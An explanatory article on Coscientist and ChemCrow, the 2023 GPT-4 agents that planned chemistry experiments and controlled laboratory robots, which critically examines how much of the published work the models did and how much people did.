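# Coscientist, ChemCrow and the first language models to run chemistry experiments

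## The machines, the models and the chemistry involved

Coscientist and ChemCrow, both from 2023, are programs in which a large language model plans chemical experiments and sends instructions to laboratory equipment. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. Both programs were built around GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI. Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes built Coscientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. A group split between EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and the University of Rochester in New York State built ChemCrow, and two colleagues from IBM later joined as authors.

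OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Four weeks later, on 11 April, both groups posted preprints, which are papers that no journal has yet reviewed. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) called their system "the Agent" in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) introduced ChemCrow in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) first used the name Coscientist in the journal version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, published in *Nature* on 20 December 2023. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) published their paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 8 May 2024 under the same title as the preprint. Google's later "AI co-scientist", whose agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, is a different system from Coscientist, and King (2026) treats the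 two separately in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It cannot look anything up or move anything, and in 2023 it was also unreliable at tasks that simple software does perfectly. Bran and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could not consistently multiply 12,345 by 98,765. Both systems addressed these limits by connecting the model to tools, meaning outside programs such as a web search, a database, a calculator or the control software of a robot. A language model that can use tools in this way is an agent, roughly as Ramos, Collison and White (2024) use the word in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*.

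A prompt and an ordinary program connect the model to its tools. The developers write the prompt, a standing instruction that names each tool and describes its use and the input it needs. They also ask the model to write its output in a fixed pattern. In ChemCrow the pattern has four labels: Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation. The model fills in the first three. The program reads the output, finds the name of a tool after "Action", stops the model from generating more text, and runs the tool on whatever follows "Action Input". It then adds the result to the text after "Observation" and starts the model again.

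For example, a user might ask how much vanillin to weigh out for 250 millilitres of a 0.02 molar solution. The model first writes that it needs the molar mass and requests the database tool with the input "vanilin". The program runs the search and adds "no match" to the model's input. With both the misspelling and the failed search now in that input, the model repeats the request with "vanillin" and gets back 152.15 grams per mole. It then sends the calculator 152.15 × 0.25 × 0.02, gets 0.76, and writes a final answer of 0.76 grams.

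When the search in the example failed, the error message went back to the model as text, just as a correct result would have, so the model could revise its request without a person stepping in. Much of what looked impressive in the 2023 papers was recovery of this kind. But the text the tools return is also the model's only information about the outside world. ChemCrow's robot tool, for instance, returns a success message when the robot's run launches, which doesn't show what is in the flask.

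In the loop, a robot is one more tool. The model writes code or a request, a program forwards it to the machine, and a result comes back. In the Coscientist preprint, the command for running an experiment could lead to a liquid-handling robot, a remote laboratory, or written directions for a person at a bench. Anyone who reads that an agent "synthesised" a compound therefore needs to check which of these happened, because a written plan, however good, doesn't mean that anyone ran the experiment.

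### A robot arm, a remote laboratory and a synthesis machine

The simplest of the machines is the OT-2, a liquid handler from the company Opentrons. Its arm carries one or two pipettes over a deck of numbered slots and moves measured volumes of liquid between containers. These are usually microplates, plastic trays that most often have 96 small wells. Users program the OT-2 in the programming language Python. Opentrons' programming guide, *Python Protocol API*, gives a complete example of about twenty lines. The code first declares a plate in slot 1, a rack of pipette tips in slot 2 and a pipette on the left mount. Four commands then make the robot pick up a tip, draw 100 microlitres from one well, release it into another and drop the tip in the trash.

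That program contains no chemical names. It refers to wells by letter and number, and whether well A1 holds solvent or acid depends on the person who filled it. According to Opentrons' *Running Protocols*, the user also picks the robot in an app, can calibrate the instruments and check the position of the plates, and presses start. If an error comes up during a run, the app pauses until someone fixes the problem or cancels. Luger Lab's checklist, *Opentrons OT-2 liquid handling robot*, adds setting out the plates beforehand and clearing away plates and used tips at the end. Someone must also have prepared the stock solutions.

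A cloud laboratory does most of those chores for a fee. Emerald Cloud Lab, just south of San Francisco, runs experiments that clients submit over the internet. Tom Ireland toured it from home for The Guardian in September 2022, while Emerald's chief executive, Brian Frezza, remotely drove a robot with a camera past more than 100 pieces of equipment working through the night. Clients write their requests in Emerald's own command language, Symbolic Lab Language. Wolfram's recorded course *Emerald Cloud Lab* explains that this language is an extension of the Wolfram Language, which is used for technical computing. Each command covers much more work than an OT-2 command does. A single function, ExperimentHPLC, orders a whole chromatography run (a method for separating the components of a liquid sample). When Boiko and colleagues submitted such a run, Emerald's software chose the column, the solvents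 and how the solvent mixture changed over time.

Ireland describes a few staff in blue coats who still work in the building. They follow instructions on screens, load the instruments with reagents and samples, lift heavy containers and unwrap samples that arrive by post. Emerald first hired scientists and technicians for this work, but it made too little use of their training, and by 2022 most of the floor staff were former Amazon employees. *Transcend the LAB*, Emerald Cloud Lab's description for customers, says that clients can also script manual techniques, such as weighing out solids or boiling off solvent under reduced pressure. To the client, a step that a person carries out may therefore look the same as one that a machine carries out. In August 2026 Emerald still marked organic and synthetic chemistry as "coming soon", so the laboratory's strength lay more in preparing and analysing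 samples than in making new molecules.

The third piece of equipment, RoboRXN, makes molecules. IBM's research laboratory in Zurich built it in 2020 from an automated synthesis machine, a website and several neural networks. A user can start with only the structure of the desired molecule. One model proposes a series of reactions for making it from commercially available chemicals. Another turns each reaction into a list of operations, such as adding, stirring or filtering, which the software sends to the machine. The second model was trained on written laboratory procedures that IBM's researchers had converted into structured steps, according to IBM Research's *RoboRXN*.

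Chemistry World, the Royal Society of Chemistry's magazine, covered a live demonstration of IBM's machine on 26 August 2020. The machine made 3-bromobenzylamine, which IBM had listed as a possible COVID-19 drug, in a single reaction that took less than an hour. IBM's Teodoro Laino stressed that the reagents were very sensitive to moisture and that the preparation would be hard even for people. The news report *IBM announces AI based chemistry lab* (2020) noted that the system could handle only five synthetic steps at its launch.

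Wendy Warr, a consultant in chemical computing, told the magazine that she expected RoboRXN to still need a lot of manual work to prepare materials and set up the robots. According to the abstract of Laino's talk *A Cloud-based AI-driven Autonomous Lab* (2023), given a month before the ChemCrow preprint, the software programs the hardware "following supervision by synthetic chemists". Bran and colleagues similarly describe "a heavy level of review and control by human operators" on automated chemical platforms in general.

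These machines differ in how much of the chemistry the sender of the instructions has to work out. A program for the OT-2 has to specify every transfer, so a language model that writes one must decide the volumes and the order of addition itself. With RoboRXN, the language model can submit the name or structure of a product, and IBM's specialised models choose the reactions and write the procedure. A successful synthesis on RoboRXN is therefore evidence about IBM's software at least as much as about GPT-4. Bran and colleagues concede this in their journal version, where they say that someone with the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

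### Molecules as text, and reactions that join them

Language models can work with molecules because chemists long ago found ways to write them as text. The usual notation is SMILES, which writes a structure as a line of characters. Ethanol is CCO, two carbon atoms and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left out because a chemist or a program can infer them. Benzene is c1ccccc1, where the lower-case letters mark an aromatic ring and the two 1s mark the atoms that close it. Order matters, since COC is a different substance, dimethyl ether. IBM's models treat a reaction as a translation from a string for the starting materials to a string for the products, and IBM claimed in 2020 that the first answer was right more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had no such specialised training, and Bran and colleagues note that it could not reliably turn a systematic chemical name into the right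 structure, a task for which ChemCrow has a tool.

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards from the target molecule. The chemist works out which simpler molecules could react to form the target, then does the same for each of those until reaching chemicals that a supplier sells. A retrosynthesis planner is software that does this search. Its output lists the ingredients and the order of the main steps. Quantities, solvent, temperature and the treatment of the mixture afterwards must be worked out separately, and a route that looks sound can fail on any of them. In TechTalks' *How artificial intelligence and robotics are changing chemical research* (2020), Laino presented RoboRXN's ability to supply both the route and the actions for each step as its main attraction.

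Much of the chemistry in the Coscientist papers is palladium cross-coupling, a family of reactions that use a palladium catalyst to join two molecular fragments. One fragment usually carries a halogen atom, such as the bromine in bromobenzene. The palladium inserts itself between the carbon and the halogen, picks up the second fragment, and is released to repeat the cycle once the two carbons have bonded. In the Suzuki reaction the second fragment carries boron, so bromobenzene and phenylboronic acid give biphenyl, which is two benzene rings joined by a single bond. In the Sonogashira reaction the second fragment is an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond, which loses the hydrogen at the end of that bond. Medicinal chemists use these reactions routinely. They also suit testing an agent because much has been published about them and the result depends on the choice of halide,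 base, solvent and ligand (the molecule that binds to the palladium and tunes its behaviour), any of which an agent can get wrong.

### What a matching peak proves

After a reaction, the chemist has a liquid that may contain the product. The standard quick test is chromatography with mass spectrometry. In gas chromatography (GC-MS), the instrument vaporises a little of the sample and sends it down a long, thin column. Different compounds travel at different speeds, so they come out at different times. As each one emerges, the mass spectrometer charges its molecules, breaks some of them up, and records the masses of the whole molecules and the pieces. Liquid chromatography (LC-MS) works similarly but carries the sample in a stream of solvent. This suits compounds that would decompose on heating, though it usually leaves the molecules in fewer pieces.

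The instrument records a peak at a certain time with a certain pattern of masses. If a pure sample of the expected product gives the same pattern at the same time in the same instrument, the product is almost certainly there. Boiko and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their Suzuki reaction, where a signal at 9.53 minutes had the mass spectrum of biphenyl. The pure sample matters because isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement, can have nearly identical mass spectra.

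The same peak does not by itself show the yield, which is the amount of product as a share of the most that the starting materials could have given. A chemist who begins with one millimole of bromobenzene, 157 milligrams, can make at most 154 milligrams of biphenyl, so 77 milligrams would be a yield of 50 per cent. Mass spectrometers are sensitive enough to detect a product at a yield of 1 or 2 per cent, and its spectrum will match the standard just as well. The size of the peak is some guide to the yield, but equal amounts of different compounds produce signals of different strength, so the chemist has to calibrate the instrument with known quantities to measure it.

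Purity is even harder to judge from the trace. A gas chromatograph does not detect salts, most palladium residues or anything else that does not vaporise, and in liquid chromatography the mass spectrometer misses any contaminant that does not ionise. Two compounds may also leave the column together. To get a yield, a chemist either calibrates or separates the product from the mixture, dries it and weighs it. Checking purity normally requires a second method, most often nuclear magnetic resonance, which detects hydrogen atoms in nearly every organic compound present. Both measurements take more time and handling than a GC-MS injection, and with the machines of 2023 a person would usually have had to do them.

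## How Coscientist turned a request into robot code

A user of Coscientist types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions", and if all goes well, a machine receives a program it can run. The system does this by passing text and numbers between GPT-4 and a few other modules. Boiko and colleagues call the central instance of GPT-4 the Planner. It works in the same kind of loop as ChemCrow but uses a simpler format. The Planner writes one of four command words in capitals, followed by a question or a piece of code. The reply comes back as a new message, where a chatbot would receive the user's next one.

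### The Planner and its four commands

The GOOGLE command takes a question in plain words. A second language model, the Web Searcher, turns the question into search terms, sends them to Google and gets back the first ten results, minus any PDFs. It can then open a page with its own BROWSE command and write an answer from the text. The Planner receives only that answer. For the preprint, Boiko and colleagues used GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and faster model, as the Web Searcher and noticed no appreciable loss of quality. Leaving out PDFs probably made the search less useful for chemistry, because journals usually publish detailed laboratory procedures in supplementary PDFs.

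PYTHON runs code without using a language model and returns whatever the code prints, or the error report if it fails. The code runs in an isolated Docker container to protect the rest of the computer from bad instructions from the Planner. DOCUMENTATION uses the manual to answer questions about how to program a particular instrument. EXPERIMENT sends finished code to the hardware or supplies a written procedure for someone to carry out by hand.

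The Planner's standing instructions also fixed the order of work. The model had to reason about its next action, search the internet, calculate every quantity and only then run the reaction. The instructions included an estimate that a task takes at least ten steps on average, and they let the model proceed without asking questions if the user's description was detailed enough. Gomes discussed this aim in *Breaking Boundaries*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* recorded after the *Nature* paper came out. His group wanted users to be able to hand over a task and leave the program to work on its own, rather than converse with it. But a request for "multiple Suzuki reactions" leaves open the scale, halide, catalyst and temperature. If the program doesn't ask about these, it has to choose them based on its searches or what GPT-4 learned in training.

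The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that the group had split the work among several models because GPT-4 could take in so little text at once in early 2023. Gomes replied that a higher text limit would not have changed the design. In his experience, separating planning from execution worked better than having one instance do everything.

### Errors that come back as text

An appendix to the preprint contains a good record of the Planner correcting its own code. The task was to study the mechanism of the Suzuki reaction. The Planner looked up the mechanism, searched for an example and chose bromobenzene with phenylboronic acid. It then wrote a few lines of Python to calculate the masses needed for 100 milligrams of biphenyl.

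The code began by importing SymPy, an algebra library that was not installed in the container, so Python stopped and reported the line number and the missing module. The Planner removed the import in its next message. The calculation was one division and two multiplications and had never used the library. The new version ran but returned nothing, because its last line only listed the two results, and Python displays a bare list of results only in an interactive session. A third version added the print command and returned 0.102 grams of bromobenzene and 0.079 grams of phenylboronic acid. These figures assume that every molecule reacts.

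Boiko and colleagues describe this kind of repair as the agent's "most remarkable reasoning capability". The SymPy error in the log supports this description, because the model had to work out for itself that it could do without the library. The empty output is weaker evidence, because the message sent back to the Planner included an instruction to use the print function, which a developer had presumably written for this mistake. How well an agent recovers from errors therefore depends partly on how helpful its developers have made the error messages.

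Feeding errors back to the model also depends on there being an error message, and Python reports only the mistakes that stop a program. In another of the preprint's logs, the Planner planned a synthesis of the sweetener aspartame and calculated the masses of the two amino acids that make up most of the molecule. The code ran without errors and returned two plausible masses, but aspartame also has a methyl group, which the planned product lacked. Similarly, the OT-2 will draw from an empty well and continue to the end of the protocol without reporting an error. Feeding errors back therefore helps to produce code that runs, but it takes a measurement or a chemist to determine whether the code carries out the right experiment.

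### Looking things up in the manual

Gomes told The Cognitive Revolution that when GPT-4 came out, it could already write nearly correct programs for the OT-2. The programs failed because Opentrons had updated its programming interface since GPT-4's training data was written. The group first fixed the code by hand, then looked for a way to give the model the current manual. They arrived at what developers now call retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

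The method relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from passages of text. The network is trained to give similar lists to passages about similar things, so if each list is treated as the coordinates of a point, passages on related subjects lie close together. Boiko and colleagues used an OpenAI model called ada to prepare embeddings of all 14 sections of the OT-2 programming manual in advance. When the Planner issued a DOCUMENTATION command, ada converted the question into a list of numbers, and a program measured the list's distance from each section's embedding. The program then selected the nearest sections, up to a limit of 7,800 tokens (words or fragments of words), which is somewhat under 6,000 English words. Another language model, the Docs Searcher, condensed these sections into an answer, emphasizing the exact names of functions and the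 values they accept.

An older kind of search engine lists which documents contain each word and ranks the matches by a formula. Boiko and colleagues preferred embeddings because they handle synonyms better, so a question about warming a plate can find a section that mentions only heating. With only 14 sections to search, the method could be simple. Gomes said they used no specialised database and compared the embeddings in NumPy, a standard Python library for arithmetic on tables of numbers.

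Retrieval mattered most for the heater–shaker, an OT-2 accessory that warms and shakes a plate, which the group needed to run reactions. Opentrons released it after GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model cannot have learned its commands from that data. GPT-4 could still guess them, since it had probably seen the commands for older accessories, and such guesses tend to look right. Coscientist's first protocol for the palladium couplings used a wrong name for a heater–shaker command. After the error message, the Planner consulted the manual and wrote a corrected version, which ran.

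This is the best evidence in either paper that Coscientist could write working code from a manual that was new to it, but it covers only one accessory, and GPT-4 could already use the rest of the programming interface. Boiko and colleagues call retrieval "critical" here, and Gomes's story of the outdated code makes that believable, but neither version's main text compares runs with and without the manual.

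### Drawing on a plate

For the first robot tests, Boiko and colleagues cut off Coscientist's internet access. They kept the "Getting Started" page of the Opentrons manual in the Planner's instructions and made the other pages available through retrieval. Coscientist had to draw on a 96-well plate with coloured liquids. One prompt asked it to "colour every other line with one colour of your choice". Other drawings were a red cross, a yellow rectangle and a blue diagonal.

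These small jobs test whether the model can treat the plate as a grid. The OT-2 has no command for a diagonal, so the program has to list the wells, for example A1, B2, C3 and so on to H8, and send the pipette to each one with a source and a volume. According to Boiko and colleagues, the results closely resembled what the prompts had asked for. They described the protocols as "mostly accurate" in April 2023 and dropped the "mostly" in the *Nature* version. They do not report in the main text of either version how many attempts the drawings took or what the less accurate protocols got wrong.

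The tests therefore show that GPT-4 could turn a one-sentence request into a working OT-2 program, but not how often it did so. Outsiders could not easily find out, because Boiko and colleagues withheld the full code and prompts at publication for safety reasons. The journal's reviewers could use the system through a web application, while everyone else got a simpler implementation that might not give the same results. Boiko and colleagues also conceded in the preprint that GPT-4's prior knowledge might have helped it in the experiments before the heater–shaker test.

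The US National Science Foundation's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* presents these tests as the first time that AI-written code would control such robots. That holds only on a narrow reading, because IBM's neural networks had been writing RoboRXN's lists of operations since 2020. Coscientist was new in using a general-purpose model, not trained for the job, to write an ordinary Python program from an everyday sentence.

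### Finding three colours

In a harder task, Coscientist had to work out which of three wells in a plate held a red solution, which a yellow and which a blue, by measuring something and interpreting the result. The log in the preprint's appendix shows that the prompt gave the three colours, the three wells (A1, B1 and C1) and a description of the equipment, although Boiko and colleagues write in *Nature* that Coscientist had to identify the colours "without any prior information". Only the order of the colours was unknown, and since there are six possible orders, a blind guess would be right one time in six.

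The Planner responded with a complete OT-2 program to move 10 microlitres of each unknown into the first three wells of a fresh plate, add 290 microlitres of water to each, and mix by drawing the liquid up and releasing it five times. Nobody had specified the dilution, but it was sensible because a strongly coloured solution can absorb so much light that the detector cannot tell one wavelength from another. The Planner followed the program with a new command, UVVIS, which Boiko and colleagues had added for this experiment. It sent the plate to a reader that shines light through each well and records how much the liquid absorbs at each wavelength.

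The Planner received the name of a file and a description of its contents, rather than the spectra themselves as text. The file held a table of 8 rows by 12 columns by 41 wavelengths, from 350 to 750 nanometres in steps of 10. The message ended with advice to think first about how different colours absorb light.

This advice contains most of the physics in the problem. A solution looks red because it absorbs green light and lets red through, so the colour it absorbs most is not the colour one sees. The Planner's reply first explained this for red, blue and yellow. The Planner then wrote code to find the wavelength of strongest absorption in each well, which gave 530, 430 and 630 nanometres. The first sample absorbed green light and was red, the second absorbed violet-blue and was yellow, and the third absorbed red and was blue. All three answers were correct. If the Planner had matched each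 peak to the colour of light at that wavelength, it would have called the third sample red, the second blue and, by elimination, the first yellow, getting all three wrong.

Boiko and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that the system needed the guiding prompt. The preprint's main text doesn't mention the prompt, although the appendix reproduces it. They don't print any attempts made without the hint, so readers can't tell whether the Planner made the mistake just described or a different one. GPT-4 did the rest of the work. It designed the transfer, kept track of which source well corresponded to which well on the new plate, and wrote an analysis that fitted the structure of the file. A chemistry student would also find the task easy once reminded about absorption. The feedback was limited too, because the measurement led to an answer and not to a further experiment, which would have made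 this a closed loop.

### Writing for Emerald's laboratory

Carnegie Mellon was setting up its own cloud laboratory with Emerald. The initial investment was about $50 million, according to Gomes, who feared that bench chemists would never learn the Symbolic Lab Language needed to use the laboratory. Coscientist grew out of his idea to let them write in English and have a language model produce the code.

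GPT-4 could not do this unaided. Labenz, who had tested an early version for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, said on The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked it for Emerald code, it made up code with very realistic syntax. He had found no documentation online that he could use to check or correct it. Gomes answered that most or all of the documentation was online when his group started, and that his student Robert MacKnight knew it well because he had worked with Emerald before. Emerald's language is a cleaner test of learning from a manual than the OT-2 is, because Boiko and colleagues say that GPT-4 did not know the language.

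They divided the problem into three parts: choosing a function, writing the code for it and finding the samples.

To test how well the model chose functions, Boiko and colleagues gave it a plain request and Emerald's guide to its experiments, which briefly describes each function. The preprint has eight examples, and they judge that the model identified the functions correctly in every one, which is generous. When asked to analyse a complex mixture, the model returned 16 functions, from liquid chromatography to X-ray diffraction. Most of them could tell a chemist something about a mixture, but a list of 16 leaves the choice to the user. For measuring the masses of compounds, one of the five suggestions was ExperimentLCMSOptions, which, according to its description, only returns a list of settings. The model could find broadly relevant functions in an unfamiliar catalogue, which helps a newcomer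 but falls well short of designing an analysis.

The documentation for a single Emerald function is long, so before the Planner wrote code for Emerald, a separate instance of GPT-4 read it in full and condensed it, keeping the syntax, options and instruments. The Planner worked from this summary. It also had to use Emerald's own terms for equipment and substances, which distinguish a Model, roughly a type of thing, from an Object, a particular item in the building. The example in *Nature* was an instruction to run ExperimentHPLC, which Emerald's laboratory carried out, but the preprint reports no such run.

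The sample was a caffeine standard, a pure solution of known content that laboratories use to check their instruments. Emerald's software chose the column and the solvent mixture, the decisions that require most of a chemist's skill in this kind of chromatography. GPT-4 picked the function, named the sample properly and wrote a request that Emerald's system accepted. That was an achievement in a language absent from its training, but the run could not show whether GPT-4 would have chosen good conditions for a difficult separation.

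The instrument also injected an air bubble with the caffeine solution. A bubble takes up part of the injected volume, so less of the sample may reach the column than the request specified, and it can disturb the trace. The code did not cause this. Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automatic quality control. They add that improving the result would take follow-up experiments, in which Coscientist would search the web for better conditions, but they report no second run. It is unclear whether the Planner, given the trace, would have noticed the bubble. A person at the instrument might well have seen it and injected again.

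In the last of the three parts, the Docs Searcher received a list of all 1,110 Model samples in Emerald's catalogue and had to return the ones that matched a search term. For "Acetonitrile", a common solvent, it returned every relevant entry. An ordinary text search would do most of this, at least when the user types the name the catalogue uses. The step is still necessary because code that refers to a solution Emerald doesn't stock will not run.

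The group had help from Emerald throughout. In the preprint they thank three people there, including the chief executive, Brian Frezza, for helping to break the documentation up into a form a program can use. One of the three, Ben Kline, became a co-author of the *Nature* paper, with Emerald as his affiliation. Gomes disclosed in the interview that he was Emerald's "AI scientific expert", and that he and Boiko had founded a company to sell a version of Coscientist. None of this casts doubt on the caffeine run, but Emerald's help does affect how far the result carries over to other users. The people who turned the manual into something GPT-4 could use had advice from the company that wrote it, and a group with only the public web pages might have found the job much harder.

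## Coscientist's palladium couplings and the human steps around them

For their main chemical experiment, Boiko and colleagues returned to the OT-2 and had Coscientist plan Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, write the robot's program and run it. This was the paper's only experiment in which a reaction took place. According to NSF, the American science funder, the team's command was "perform Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions". Both reactions date from the 1970s, so the system could draw on half a century of published chemistry.

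### What people put on the robot

The robot held two microplates. The source plate contained stock solutions of phenylboronic acid (the partner for a Suzuki reaction), phenylacetylene (the partner for a Sonogashira), several aryl halides (aromatic rings that carry a halogen, such as bromobenzene), two catalysts and two bases, and the solvent dimethylformamide. The reactions would take place in the target plate, which sat on the heater–shaker. According to the preprint's acknowledgements, four chemistry groups at Carnegie Mellon supplied some of the chemicals, and Kevin Noonan's group supplied others and gave access to its GC-MS instrument.

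People settled much of the chemistry before the model received its prompt, because they chose the solvent, the type of base and the list of halides when they filled the source plate. Chemists usually run Suzuki reactions with an inorganic base such as potassium carbonate, often with some water. Boiko and colleagues name two bases, triethylamine and DBU, which are organic liquids that dissolve in the solvent and so suit a robot that can only move liquids. The preprint names three halides. If there were no others, Coscientist had twelve combinations of halide, catalyst and base for each reaction, and it also had to choose the amounts. Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that their equipment limited the range of compounds, and they tested selection from larger libraries only on a computer.

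The command that NSF quotes cannot have been the whole input. Coscientist had no camera, so someone must have supplied written information about what was in each well. The prompt for the colour test described the equipment, and the couplings must have needed at least as much detail, including the concentration of every solution.

### From a web search to a protocol that ran

Coscientist first searched the web for the two reactions, the proportions of the ingredients and the usual conditions. Over repeated runs, about half of the pages it retrieved came from Wikipedia, though journals of the American Chemical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry were among its five most frequent sources. An encyclopaedia article is a reasonable place to look up coupling partners and catalysts for reactions this well known. It doesn't give the volume of a particular stock solution to put in a well, so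 the model had to work that out.

That step is simple arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan calls for 10 micromoles of bromobenzene and the stock solution is 0.5 molar. The robot must then transfer 20 microlitres. If the plan calls for one and a half times as much phenylboronic acid, from a solution of the same strength, the robot must transfer 30 microlitres. If it also calls for 5 per cent as much catalyst as bromobenzene, that is half a micromole, or 25 microlitres of a 0.02 molar solution. These volumes are correct only if people made the solutions at the stated strengths. If someone had made the catalyst solution at half the stated strength, the program would have run just as smoothly and put half the intended catalyst in the well.

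Coscientist then wrote the protocol with a wrong heater–shaker command, which it corrected using the manual, and the program ran. Boiko and colleagues do not describe the system finding and correcting a chemical mistake in this experiment, such as an unsuitable temperature or too little base.

### Choices that changed from run to run

In the run that Boiko and colleagues describe in the preprint, the model chose bromobenzene for the Suzuki reaction and iodobenzene for the Sonogashira. It chose triethylamine as the base and palladium bound to an N-heterocyclic carbene, a ring-shaped ligand that holds the metal tightly, as the catalyst. Its output described this catalyst as a more efficient, modern approach.

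In other runs, the model sometimes chose *p*-nitroiodobenzene because it reacts quickly in oxidative addition, the insertion step of the palladium cycle, and sometimes bromobenzene because it is reactive but less toxic than the iodides.

The first reason is textbook chemistry. Carbon–iodine bonds are weaker than carbon–bromine bonds, and a nitro group draws electrons out of the ring, which speeds up the insertion. A chemist would also weigh speed against toxicity. But the two reasons lead to different halides, and the task had not changed between the runs. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues attributed similar variation in a planning exercise on the Suzuki reaction to a high "temperature", a setting that makes a language model more likely to pick words other than the most probable one. The explanation probably holds for the couplings too. If so, the model's stated reasons are poor evidence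 of how it made its choices, even though they are decent arguments for them.

For the *Nature* version, Boiko and colleagues counted the model's choices over multiple runs. It chose bromobenzene more often for Suzuki reactions than for Sonogashira reactions, which agrees with common practice, since Sonogashira reactions go most easily with iodides. In the Suzuki runs it paired the base DBU more often with PEPPSI–IPr, a ready-made complex of palladium and a carbene ligand, and in the Sonogashira runs this preference switched. They offer no chemical explanation for the switch. They suggest that running a model many times could help researchers study its reasoning. That seems right, but it would take enough runs to tell a preference from chance, and the main text doesn't say how many they did.

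"Autonomous chemical research with large language models" states that Coscientist "does not make chemistry mistakes", giving the example that it never selected phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. This is an easy test, because a Sonogashira reaction by definition uses an alkyne, and phenylacetylene is the only alkyne the paper mentions on the plate. A better test would have included reagents that look suitable but fail.

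"Run" is also ambiguous here, because a run of the model produces a plan and a program that the robot doesn't necessarily carry out. The spectra in the paper come from one Suzuki mixture and one Sonogashira mixture. The counts therefore show that the plans were usually sensible, but not how often the reactions worked.

### The signals at 9.53 and 12.92 minutes

GC-MS showed the expected product in both reaction mixtures. In the Suzuki mixture, the signal at 9.53 minutes had the mass of biphenyl, 154, and a fragment at 76, roughly the mass of one of its two rings. In the Sonogashira mixture, the signal at 12.92 minutes also had the expected mass, and Boiko and colleagues write that its fragment pattern "looks very close" to that of the reference compound. With iodobenzene or bromobenzene as the halide, the product is diphenylacetylene, two benzene rings joined through a pair of triple-bonded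 carbons, with a mass of 178. The *Nature* figure shows a pure standard beside each mixture, which makes the identification much firmer than in the preprint, whose figure is labelled only as an analysis of the two mixtures.

Finding biphenyl does not quite prove that the intended Suzuki reaction produced it. Palladium can also join two molecules of phenylboronic acid, a common side reaction that air encourages. This also gives biphenyl, so the mass spectrum and retention time cannot distinguish the two sources. The side reaction usually produces small amounts, so the intended coupling probably produced most of the biphenyl. A well without bromobenzene would have shown whether the side reaction contributed, as would a halide with a distinguishing group. If Coscientist had used *p*-nitroiodobenzene in the analysed run, the intended product would have been 4-nitrobiphenyl, which phenylboronic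 acid alone cannot form.

The Sonogashira result doesn't have this problem. Joining two molecules of phenylacetylene gives a product with four carbons between the rings and a mass of 202, so it is easy to tell apart from diphenylacetylene.

Boiko and colleagues give no yield for either reaction in the main text of the preprint or of the *Nature* paper, nor do they say how many times they repeated the reactions. The matching signals don't give a yield either. Detecting the product is reasonable evidence that a language model can get a robot to run a known reaction, but a chemist who needs the compound would want to know the yield first. Later demonstrations have reported yields. R&D World describes one with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and an agent from the company Molecule.one in which 10,080 copper-mediated couplings raised the mean yield from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, and chemists then repeated representative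 reactions by hand.

### Who did each step

The table shows how the work was divided, from the first decision to the last. Where neither version of the paper identifies who did a step, the third column gives the reasons for the entry.

| Step | Done by | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the two reactions | People | The command named them |
| Choosing and obtaining the chemicals | People | Other Carnegie Mellon groups supplied them |
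| Making the stock solutions and filling the source plate | People | Inferred: the solutions were in place when Coscientist began |
| Describing the plates and equipment to the model | People | Inferred: the model could not see them |
| Searching for conditions | Coscientist | Stated |
| Choosing the partner, halide, catalyst and base | Coscientist, from the plate | Stated |
| Calculating volumes and writing the program | Coscientist | Stated |
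| Correcting the command name | Coscientist, using the manual | Stated |
| Transferring the liquids, heating and shaking | OT-2 and heater–shaker | The program controlled them |
| Moving the plates | People | Stated |
| Preparing and running the GC-MS samples | People, most likely | Another group provided the instrument |
| Choosing reference compounds and judging the match | People, most likely | Neither version describes the model receiving the data |

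Boiko and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that people moved the plates by hand, but add that "no human decision-making was involved". That is a fair description of the steps between the prompt and the end of the robot's program. The model picked the ingredients from those available, set the amounts and fixed its own code, and nothing in the paper or the preprint suggests that a person overruled it. The preprint's list of contributions does say that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments, but it doesn't explain what the assistance was. It may have been only carrying plates.

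The claim is wrong if it covers the whole experiment. People chose the two palladium couplings as the test, picked reagents from which a reasonable plan could be put together, and decided in the prompt what the model would know about the plate. Each of these decisions made success more likely. None of them is improper, since chemists set up experiments for students in much the same way, but a student who is given the right reagents has a much easier job than one who has to order them.

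The couplings also needed human judgement at the end. To compare the Suzuki mixture with pure biphenyl, someone had to know which halide the model had used, work out the product and obtain a sample of it. In Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions*, Gomes says that Coscientist designs experiments for the hardware it has, "and then executes them and analyses results". It did so in the colour test, where the Planner wrote the code that read the spectra. In the couplings, according to the published accounts, the system's part ended when the robot's program finished. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* goes further than Gomes and credits the system with "the full range of the experimental process", a claim the couplings do not support.

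Because the chromatograms apparently never went back to the Planner, the system had no chance to decide what to change after a disappointing result, which is the decision that takes up most of a chemist's time in this kind of work. A low yield of biphenyl might call for a different base, a higher temperature or a fresh bottle of boronic acid, and choosing among these takes more understanding than assembling a first attempt from published conditions. Boiko and colleagues did test whether GPT-4 could learn from earlier results, but they used yields that other laboratories had already published, not results from the robot.

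## Coscientist's tests without a robot: written syntheses and the yield game

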